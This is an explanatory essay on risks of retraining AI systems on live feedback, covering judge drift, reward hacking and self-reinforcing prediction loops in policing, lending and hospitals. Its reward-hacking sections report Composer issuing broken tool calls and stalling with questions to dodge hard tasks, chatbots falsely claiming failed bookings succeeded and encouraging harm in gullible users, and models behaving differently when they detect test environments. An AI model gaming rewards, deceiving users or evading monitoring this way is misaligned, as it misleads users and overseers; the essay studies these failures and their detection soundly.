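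A new version of an LLM judge can be stricter or more lenient than the last. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested five version changes on 977 Portuguese student essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. All five changed the average score, with shifts ranging from a 133-point drop to a 125-point rise. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient in one update and 133 points stricter in the next. To a school that switched judges at that second update, its students' writing would have appeared to get much worse.

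The change may also be more complicated than a higher or lower average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item *x* as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of qualities such as soundness and novelty, *w* is the weight it gives each quality, *b* is its general leniency and *g* turns the result into a score. If only *b* changes, all the items shift together and the operator can correct the scores. If *w* changes, some items swap places, and no adjustment of the old scores can predict the new ones. If *g* becomes flat, the judge gives nearly everything the same score. Zhang and Yang found this last problem after an update to a Mistral model, which gave 93% of research proposals an identical score while still writing a different justification for each.

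One proposal is to run a fixed test of about 200 calls on anchor items before a new version of the judge model scores anything that matters. The operator first checks whether the new version still separates good items from bad ones, and doesn't use it if it can't. The operator then checks whether the ranking has changed by more than it does when the same version runs twice. If it has, the operator should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, recalibrating is enough.

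The test takes few resources, but its results are approximate. An update to Google's Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchor items but 0.11 stricter on a larger pool of ordinary proposals, where the true difference may have been zero. For an update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors instead underestimated the shift, at 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the pool. An operator should therefore also check a sample of current work before relying on the correction.

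Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays would detect the four largest of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Calibrating a judge with 100 human-scored essays removed most of its general bias but not its errors on individual essays. After calibration, one of the strictest judges still placed 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark.

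An operator may not be able to keep the old version indefinitely. A provider withdrew access to one of the judges midway through Sunkavalli's study. An operator can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but it also has to keep the prompt unchanged. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a silent change of standard by giving a model a stricter instruction without changing its weights.

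If the support assistant's scores fall, either the assistant or its judge may have changed. The operator can check by having the judge rescore stored answers from January. If the judge now gives those answers lower scores, the judge has changed. If it doesn't, the newer answers are probably worse, or customers are asking harder questions.

### When the standard ought to change

The main objection to holding labelers' standards steady is that people's wishes change, and a model that learns from them should change too. Levari and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary concepts. A shopper should start to accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start to treat jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

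People may also need to see a system's outputs before they know what they want from it. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They built a tool that helps people write tests for a language model's outputs, and observed that users need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs users had seen. The support assistant's reviewers might at first approve replies that quote the whole refund policy, then realize after a hundred replies that customers only want to know whether they will get their money back. Using an anchor set to hold the reviewers to their first standard would then preserve their mistake.

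A standard can be steady even if labelers disagree. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that most disagreements in their data were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and they attribute many of these to the indirect, ironic style of Setswana political comment. An operator can record such a split, for example that two of three people found a reply acceptable, and watch whether it changes over time.

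Standards should sometimes change, as the objection holds, but that doesn't justify letting them change unnoticed. The record of a deliberate change includes its date, the reason for it, who is responsible, the old and new rules, examples of items whose labels should change, and the first version of the model that will learn from the new rule. If the decision turns out to be wrong, the operator can find the affected labels and reverse it. When standards drift, nobody knows when the change began or which labels to distrust.

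After such a decision, the panel should relabel the anchor set under the new rule and keep the old labels for comparison. The operator must also update its old training data, or the model will learn from two standards at once. If the new refund rule affects 800 of 10,000 stored labels, relabeling those 800 is enough.

Labelers should be able to propose a change to the standard, since they see the awkward cases first, but they shouldn't each adopt one on their own. The engineers who train the model shouldn't decide alone either, because a looser standard could make their results look better. For the support assistant, the head of customer service could decide after hearing from labelers and customers, including those whose needs differ from the majority's. For the wrist-fracture program, clinicians should decide what counts as a fracture, and the manufacturer would have to check that the new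 definition still fits the plan the FDA authorized.

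## Whether live use exposes reward hacking or hides it

Even when customers are honest and labelers apply a steady standard, a model can find an unintended way to score well. Behdin and colleagues expect real outcomes to correct this, but supporters of loop controls doubt it. Cursor, which makes the code-completion system Tab, has described the results of training a second product on live feedback.

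### Cursor's five-hour loop

That product is Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits a user's code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor retrains it on users' reactions. Software in the editor records what users do after each response. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions, converts them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

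In live A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the developer's own figures, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the model trains on, as with Tab.

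A model can improve such figures by avoiding hard requests. Suppose it receives 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and users keep 95% of its easy edits and 50% of its hard ones. If it attempts everything, users keep 77 of 100 edits. If it avoids the hard requests, they keep 57 of 60, so the rate rises from 77% to 95% even though users keep 20 fewer edits. The post gives no evidence that this explains Cursor's gains, but Composer did learn to avoid hard work in two other ways.

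### Why a broken tool call paid off

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in the right format. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Some invented rewards show the incentive. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1. If the model's chance of success is *p*, the average reward for an honest attempt is

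p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A discarded example has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. The broken call therefore has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is below 0, that is, when *p* is below 0.5.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

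Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the invented numbers, a broken call then gets −1, so an honest attempt is better if it has any chance of success.

Training didn't have to reward the broken calls directly. On hard tasks, it kept making honest attempts less likely, which made other outputs, including broken calls, more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but AI Beat's *The Agent Learns to Dodge* (2026) points out that the model didn't need to know it was cheating.

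A developer can create the same gap by discarding attempts that run too long, because a model that is about to fail can avoid the penalty by continuing until it reaches the limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites research in which this practice made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding overlong attempts in small trials and decided to keep them in training.

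### When a clarifying question is a way out

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that, left unchecked, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, although the post doesn't describe exactly how.

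This hack is harder to fix because a question is sometimes the right response. With the same invented rewards, suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.4. The model then earns more by asking than by editing when 2p − 1 is below −0.4, that is, when *p* is below 0.3. A smaller penalty would allow more evasion, and a penalty of 1 would stop the model from asking even when a request made no sense.

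An operator could instead score each question by what happens after the user answers it. If the answer raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, the expected reward rises from −0.2 to +0.8. If the model asked only to stall, the chance stays at 40% and the model gains nothing. The operator would then have to link each question to a result that may come much later, and decide what to do when the user never replies.

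### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit every step from data collection to scoring. But they argue that live use also makes hacking "harder for the model to get away with". A cheating model in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas in live use people who need working code will object, which makes each attempted hack something like a bug report.

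Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gives some support to the view that live use exposes reward hacking. He says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and behave differently there. Live use shows engineers how the model behaves with real users.

Cursor's experience also counts against the claim. Cursor found the clarifying questions by watching the editing rate, and the post mentions no complaints from users. Cheating can be detected in simulated training too. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a later version of the model sometimes recovered code that a training task had deleted. In one case it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and extracted a missing function signature. AI monitoring tools helped Cursor find and diagnose these hacks, with no users involved.

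The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". If it does, a higher reward means a better model. But reward hacking happens where the reward fails to capture what users want.

A live experiment at Meta shows how users can reward the wrong thing. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, then used its predictions as part of another model's reward. They compared three versions of the second model, each on at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the version that gave them a small weight received 9.7% more hearts, and the version with three times that weight received 28% more.

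Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions trained for hearts. The most visible change the researchers saw in the replies was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. They also found that too much training for hearts could lead the model to repeat closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, often when someone was ending a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye was an easy way to earn more hearts and gave users no reason to object.

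The heart predictor had looked trustworthy because, across ten earlier models, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave, but Meta hadn't trained any of those models to earn hearts. People who gave more hearts were also more likely to keep using the chatbot, but that doesn't mean that training a model to collect hearts makes people more satisfied. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor to screen new versions only alongside separate checks on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

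Programmers are probably better at spotting reward hacking than people who want a friendly chat, because code that doesn't run is hard to overlook. They may still be slow to notice a security flaw in code that runs.

### Failures that users can't see

The problem is worse when users can't check what the system tells them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip.

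In another test, simulated users asked a chatbot for advice about harmful behavior, such as drug use. Some were gullible and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the behavior. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues in their background information. It encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

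The obvious remedies had limited effects. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even as 75% of it, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove problematic conversations before training often helped. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then became more likely to steer people away from booking.

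Tests with simulated users can't measure how often this happens in real products, and the researchers deliberately set up situations where harmful answers earned good ratings. The general problem has since appeared in live services, most visibly in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users. Meta's experiment is a milder case with real people, but it provides no evidence that the chatbot singled out vulnerable users.

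### Answers that persuade without being right

People can be poor judges even when they are trying to find mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long article or story, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The researchers compared models before and after training on rewards designed to imitate human judgment.

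After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and their programs 14 points more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% under one reward and from 47% to 70% under another. They also accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples themselves could be fooled the same way.

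Later work has cast doubt on these numbers. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The model that answered the questions received only the beginning of each text, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The model that supplied the reward received none of the text, so it could reward the right answer only by luck.

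The critics repeated one of the three experiments with the full texts, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

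Wen's group defends the design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the text from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long articles.

The original numbers can't safely be treated as typical of well-designed training after the critique, but the critique strengthens the case for checking what a judge can see. When the person giving the reward can't check the answer, the model learns mostly how to sound right. Customers often rate answers they can't yet check. For example, someone who asks the support assistant whether a warranty covers a cracked kettle usually rates the reply before finding out whether the company will honor it.

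### Mistaking luck for improvement

An accurate reward can also reinforce a bad shortcut. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested agents that perform tasks on websites and save lessons from each task in a text memory. The researchers told the memory system truthfully whether each task had succeeded, so this was not strictly a test of reward hacking.

In some tasks, the agent had to use a map website to find the distance between two places, and the site didn't always load. The agent sometimes estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere, which ignores roads. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to count as correct, and the agent saved the method as a useful lesson. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the formula in later tasks.

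The study also shows how easily an operator could mistake chance for progress. Each experiment ran three times, and adding a memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points. WebArena is a benchmark of 812 web tasks whose usual order starts with easier ones. In that order, the better of the two memory methods raised average success by 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be chance. With the tasks in random order, performance fell by 4.5 points.

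Giving the memory system more information, including the scoring rules and error messages, recovered 31% of the loss. But the operator of a live service can't repeat the tasks in a different order, as researchers can, so a small improvement after an update is weak evidence that the system has learned something useful.

### Comparing the reward with what happened

The customer calls suggested earlier let the operator compare the support assistant's reward with an outcome. Suppose the reward is the share of tickets closed, and it rises from 70% to 80%. The operator calls 200 randomly chosen customers before the rise and another 200 after it, and the share who say their problem was solved falls from 65% to 62%.

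A three-point fall could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points. But if the assistant had really improved, the second figure should also have risen by about ten points. It is 13 points below that expected level, which is much harder to explain by chance. The operator can therefore detect that the two measures no longer move together before it can show that service has become worse.

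This check would miss any hack that deceives the customers being called. A customer who wrongly believes her flight is booked will say the problem is solved. The operator also needs to track later outcomes, such as whether she had a valid ticket on the day of travel, or whether a programmer had to undo an edit a month later.

Delayed outcomes come too late to prevent damage. If Cursor released a version every five hours, it would release 144 more during a 30-day wait. The result would still be useful if the operator had recorded which version made each edit, but later versions might already have learned the same bad habit. The check would also miss harm that people don't report or that they blame on something else.

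Jackson and colleagues expect some feedback to become slower. Users now usually react to an edit within an hour, but agents that work alone for hours will get fewer reactions, each to a finished piece of work. Those reactions should be harder to game than reactions to a single edit.

### Counting what the model does

Tracking a model's behavior can reveal a hack while the reward is still rising. The operator can track how often a coding agent edits, asks questions, makes broken tool calls and gives up. For the support assistant, the operator can track transfers to human agents, refusals and conversation length. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal. Cursor sometimes adds rewards to discourage such habits.

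These rates may change for reasons other than a change in the model, such as users starting to make vaguer requests, which could lower the editing rate. The operator can check by keeping a random 1% of users on the reference version. If the rate falls for them too, the requests have probably changed, but if it falls only for users of the new version, the model has changed.

Monitoring rates would miss any behavior that nobody thought to count and any hack that doesn't change the counts. For example, a model could make the same number of edits but choose safer, less useful ones. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to score better on a measure of complexity, a hack that wouldn't change the number of edits.

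The operator also needs to audit the examples that never reach training, because discarded data made Composer's first hack possible. It can compare discard rates for easy and hard tasks. If the pipeline discards 2% of examples overall but 15% of those from the hardest tasks, someone should read a sample of the discarded examples. This would probably have exposed the broken calls, but it would miss hacks in examples kept for training and customers who give up before the system records anything.

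### Looking at groups and reading conversations

Overall figures can hide a problem that affects only a few people, as Williams and colleagues found. The operator should therefore break down its rewards, outcomes and rates of behavior by groups such as new customers, users of each language and people asking about health or money. It can also examine the groups whose ratings rose most after an update. These checks would miss a model that singles out people by a trait the operator hasn't recorded, such as gullibility, and figures for small groups are noisy.

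Reading real conversations can help detect reward hacking that affects groups of users nobody has defined. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 200 conversations will include about four of theirs, with about a 2% chance of including none. If only 0.2% of users are vulnerable, that chance rises to about 67%. A public benchmark of any size could miss the behavior, because its questions may lack the cues that trigger it.

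The readers should see everything the system did, including tool calls hidden from the user. In the booking example, the lie is obvious to anyone who can see the error message. The readers should also check some answers against the facts without a strict time limit, since they may otherwise accept a persuasive wrong answer. Their standards may drift, so they need anchor items too.

AI judges can read far more conversations than people can. In Williams and colleagues' tests, these judges recognized open encouragement of harmful behavior but often missed subtler manipulation. Both people and AI judges would also miss a hack that looks harmless in any one conversation. For example, a single clarifying question seems reasonable, and Composer's habit of asking them became visible only in the falling rate of edits.

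### Reviewing changes to the reward

Engineers usually respond to a hack by changing the reward, which can introduce another hack. For example, a penalty on clarifying questions might make a coding agent guess what the user wants. The operator should therefore review a change to the reward as carefully as a change to the product. Before the change, an engineer would write down its purpose, the behavior it should alter and the side effects to watch for. Someone with no stake in the model's scores would have to approve it.

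The operator can then score the same stored conversations with the old and new rewards and see which ones change rank. Next, it can train a version of the model on the new reward and give it to a small share of users. It should keep calculating the old reward for a while, to help tell whether a jump in the average score reflects only the new scoring rule. The review of stored conversations would miss hacks they don't contain, including any that the model learns only after training on the new reward.

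A monitor stops being an independent check once engineers add it to the reward, which they may be tempted to do whenever one succeeds. If calls to customers reveal a hack, for example, engineers could train the assistant on the results. This might fix the immediate problem, but the assistant would then be learning to do well on the calls, and the operator would need another independent measure to tell whether it was helping customers.

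## Whether a system can detect errors that its own outputs create

Reward hacking depends on a flawed score. A system can also learn something false from accurate but incomplete records, because its own decisions determine what gets recorded.

Suppose two city districts each have one incident a day. The police records happen to show 11 past incidents in District A and 10 in District B. The city has one patrol, and software sends it each morning to the district with more recorded incidents. An incident enters the records only if the patrol is there to see it. On the first day the patrol goes to A and finds that day's incident, so A's total rises to 12. After 30 days, the records show 41 incidents in A and 10 in B.

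Those records would give the police no reason to suspect an error. The software predicted an incident in A on 30 days and the patrol found one every time, so its measured accuracy is 100%. The records do not include the 30 incidents in B. Retraining would only strengthen the software's predictions for A, because the records now show about four times as much crime there as in B. Retraining every hour would strengthen them sooner.

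### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is about. This influence can make a prediction appear right or make it wrong. The film service's wrong guess about a fan of war films led to the clicks that seemed to confirm it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and the road fills up.

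Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this idea into a theory of retraining. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss, or error, on data that don't depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues instead let D(θ) stand for the cases and outcomes that result from deploying the model with weights θ. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss ℓ on the data that it helps to bring about:

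PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

An operator who retrains after each release chooses the weights that best fit the data produced under the previous ones:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

If this process returns the weights it started with, the model has reached a *stable point*. It is then the best available fit to the data its own use produces, and further retraining does not change the weights.

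Retraining is certain to reach a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit. The loss must be *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upward around a single best fit, and γ measures how sharply it curves. β limits how much a change in the data can change the direction in which training pushes the weights. The model's influence on the world therefore has to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best fit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

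The ratio works like *g* in the earlier formula for compounding errors, except that it shrinks the distance to the stable point, which may not be the truth. The guarantee also doesn't cover many real systems. A neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex. The patrol software breaks the condition in another way, because changing the records by two incidents can move the entire patrol.

### Why a stable point may be a bad one

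Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same arithmetic can describe loans. Suppose that 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another, equally large group would repay if nobody scored them. The lender offers better terms to people with high scores, so the repayment rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point a score is above 50% and falls by the same amount for each point below.

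At the stable point, the model gives the two groups scores of 75% and 25%, and exactly those shares repay. The lender's records contain no sign of a mistake, and they can't show that 30% of the weaker group would have repaid without the worse terms.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. They write that a model can reduce its performative risk either by learning, which means fitting the current data better, or by *steering* people toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

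In the loan example, the model with the lowest performative risk makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict by pushing the two groups' repayment rates further apart. It gives the groups exaggerated scores of 83% and 17%, and about 77% and 23% repay. The weaker group ends up worse off than at the stable point. Even minimizing performative risk is therefore a poor goal for a lender that cares what happens to its borrowers.

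Under related conditions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points lie close to the model with the lowest performative risk, at a distance that depends on how strongly predictions affect the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

A system also can't reliably detect these errors by checking whether its predictions come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can match the resulting outcomes, even within subgroups, while its performative risk is as high as possible. For instance, if a model gives everyone a 50% chance of an outcome and this causes half of them to have it, the forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which people those will be.

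### Simulations of predictive policing

The best-known study of this problem in policing is Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used drug-crime records from Oakland, California, to run a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software, for every day of 2011. They then compared the locations it selected with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey.

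The survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm mostly chose places that were already overrepresented in the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

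To test the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The software then assigned an increasingly high probability to most crime being in the targeted places.

These are simulations, and the news outlet The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police department, and that independent reviews are scarce because vendors haven't released their raw data. PredPol told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it doesn't predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This limits what the study can show about PredPol's product, but by giving that reason PredPol also concedes that records produced by police discretion make poor training data.

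The patrol example uses an extreme rule, since the patrol always goes to the district with more records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a less extreme rule, in which an officer picks a district at random each day with probability proportional to its recorded incidents. The paper models the records as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each district. The officer draws a ball, returns it, visits the district of that color, and adds another ball of the same color if a crime occurs there.

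If both districts have the same crime rate, chance and the starting records determine how the officer's time is eventually divided. Starting from 11 and 10 balls, the long-run share of patrols in district A would fall between about 42% and 63% two times out of three, and the system would never detect that the correct share is 50%. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all their time in the district with the 11% rate.

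Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. If patrols had been proportional to estimated crime, they would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first area, but in the simulation that share moved toward 100%. Including residents' reports, which don't depend on where the officer goes, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Google Flu Trends, a deployed system that estimated flu cases from people's searches, may have contributed to its own errors. It predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac write that many people blame a change in Google's own search suggestions, which began offering flu-related queries to people who didn't have flu.

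### Hospital records change when doctors use a model

A prediction in a hospital can cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. Two simulations based on real intensive-care records show that both effects can make later versions of a model worse.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied predictions that cause the outcomes they predict. For example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so the doctor offers comfort care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The hospital records the death, and the next version of the model learns from that record. The researchers simulated this in what they call a worst-case analysis, using 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital. They assumed that doctors fully trusted the model and changed the recorded outcome to death whenever the model wrongly predicted death.

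False alarms kept increasing as the model was updated. In one test, AUC, a common measure of model quality, stayed flat because it measures how well a model ranks people who die above people who survive. That ranking hardly changed while the model labeled more and more survivors as likely to die.

In the study, a model updated over the years did better than a frozen one when the records were clean, but worse when the model's own errors had corrupted them. Updating only on the newest data was especially harmful in the second case, although that method adapts fastest to changes the model didn't cause.

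Vaid's group studied a model whose predictions help doctors prevent deaths. Suppose 100 patients show a dangerous pattern, and 40 of them would die without special care. The model flags patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, so it flags them all, and doctors save 20. The records now show a risk of 20% instead of 40%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will stop flagging this pattern, and 20 more of every 100 such patients may die.

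In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used records of 130,000 intensive-care patients to simulate repeated retraining of a model that predicts death. Averaged over all the retrainings, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 60% to 48% when its correct warnings saved 5% of the patients concerned, and to 41% when they saved half. The simulation also assumed that neglect killed 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly expected to survive, so these figures combine the effects of the lives saved and the lives lost. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that in the study's published version, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity through retraining.

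One model can also damage another by changing the records it learns from. The researchers simulated a hospital that uses one model to prevent kidney injury and later trains a second to predict death. Some patients who avoided kidney injury also avoided dying, so their records linked dangerous signs with survival. The second model learned from these changed records before it was ever used.

These effects make a drop in measured accuracy hard to interpret. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond by giving fluids and the patient's blood pressure does not fall, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyzes models that harm patients without losing measured accuracy. A hospital that replaced every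 model whose accuracy fell could therefore discard helpful models while keeping harmful ones.

### Models that train on their own text

A system that writes text can fill its training data with its own output. For example, if human agents send most of a support assistant's suggested replies unchanged, the next version will learn largely from the previous version's phrasing.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model of 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for nine generations. They scored each model on real text using perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. When trained without any of the original data, later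 models scored 20 to 28 points worse.

Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one reply in a thousand explains how to use a kettle with one hand, and the next version trains on 1,000 generated replies. The chance that none of them contains this advice is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Once the advice is missing from the data, a model that trains only on its predecessor's output has no way to get it back.

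The first experiment discarded all the original data, which few companies would do. In a second experiment, Shumailov and colleagues also trained each generation on a random 10% of the real text, and performance got only slightly worse. The two experiments also differed in how long the models trained, so the real text may not explain the whole improvement. The result is still good evidence that keeping some real data helps, at least for a small model, but it doesn't establish that 10% would be enough for other systems.

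The operator can keep real data only if it knows which data are real, so the source record for each reply should also show whether a person or a model wrote it, and how much of a model's draft a person edited. The operator should add this label when the text is created, because telling the two apart later is much harder. The label can still miss indirect influence, since an agent who reads a suggestion and then writes her own reply may borrow half of it. The operator therefore also needs some replies from agents who saw no suggestion.

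The operator can also measure whether the system's outputs are becoming less varied. One measure is the *effective number* of categories,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of outputs in category *i*. If a film service recommends four genres equally often, N is 4. If one genre's share grows to 85% and the others fall to 5% each, N drops to 1.8. But viewers may simply have come to prefer war films, and the measure can't distinguish a change in taste from a change in what the service offered. For that, the operator needs viewers whose choices the system didn't influence.

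### Withholding the output from a random few

A system can't use the records it produces to detect errors that its own outputs create, however quickly it learns. It needs evidence that it would receive regardless of what it predicted. The most direct way to get this is a *randomized holdout*, a small random group for whom the operator withholds or varies the system's output.

The film service could show a random 1% of viewers a selection that the model didn't choose. If supposed fans of war films choose one 40% of the time from their usual page but 12% from this neutral selection, their clicks mostly reflect what the service displayed. A holdout like this also separates drift from the system's own effects. In the earlier example, if questions about cancellation double even among customers whose chats go only to human agents, the price increase is the likelier cause. If they don't double in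 that group, the assistant is probably prompting the questions.

The comparison fails if the system's influence reaches the holdout indirectly. A seller who gets no suggested price for her bicycle will still look at other listings whose prices the software suggested. The resale site would have to withhold suggestions from whole cities, or switch them on and off by the week, as Lyft did with its matching policies.

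Withholding the output completely isn't always necessary. The operator can vary it at random, provided it records the probability of each choice. Suppose the patrol software sends the officer to District A with a probability of 90% and to District B with a probability of 10%. After 100 days the officer will have found about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the probability of a visit gives

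90 / 0.9 = 100 and 10 / 0.1 = 100

which is the right answer for both districts. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, and survey designers have used it since the 1950s. Ensign and colleagues applied a version of it by discarding records instead of weighting them. When police visit a district 90% of the time, their method drops 90% of the incidents found there. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this brought patrols close to the estimated crime rates without any change to the software itself, though the results remained noisy. It may fail if police notice or record crime unevenly, because weighting corrects only for how often they visit.

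Weighting can't correct the original patrol example, because the probability of visiting B was zero and no weight can make up for incidents that nobody saw. Weighting also requires the operator to log each probability when the system makes the decision, since after several updates it may be impossible to work out how likely an earlier version was to make a given choice.

Supporters of continuous learning need not object to collecting evidence that can reveal errors a system's own outputs create. A reinforcement learner already does this when it sometimes tries an option it doesn't expect to be best. It stops if it always picks the option it currently rates highest, or if the operator removes the random choices because they look like mistakes.

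### What random approvals can teach a lender

Lenders observe repayment only from the people they approve. If a model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the lender gets no repayment data from them that could reveal the error.

Suppose a lender approves 20,000 applicants, of whom 19,000 repay, and its model rejects another 10,000. The lender approves a random 2% of the rejected applicants, or 200 people, and 150 of them repay. Each had a 2% chance of approval and so represents 1/0.02 = 50 rejected applicants. The lender can estimate that

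150 × 50 = 7,500

of the 10,000 would have repaid. With 200 people, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 6,900 and 8,100. If the model had predicted 5,000, it is seriously underestimating these applicants.

The weights also matter when the lender retrains. Without them, the 200 random approvals would have little effect on the estimate because there are 20,000 ordinary ones, and the repayment rate for all applicants would appear to be 94.8% instead of 88.3%.

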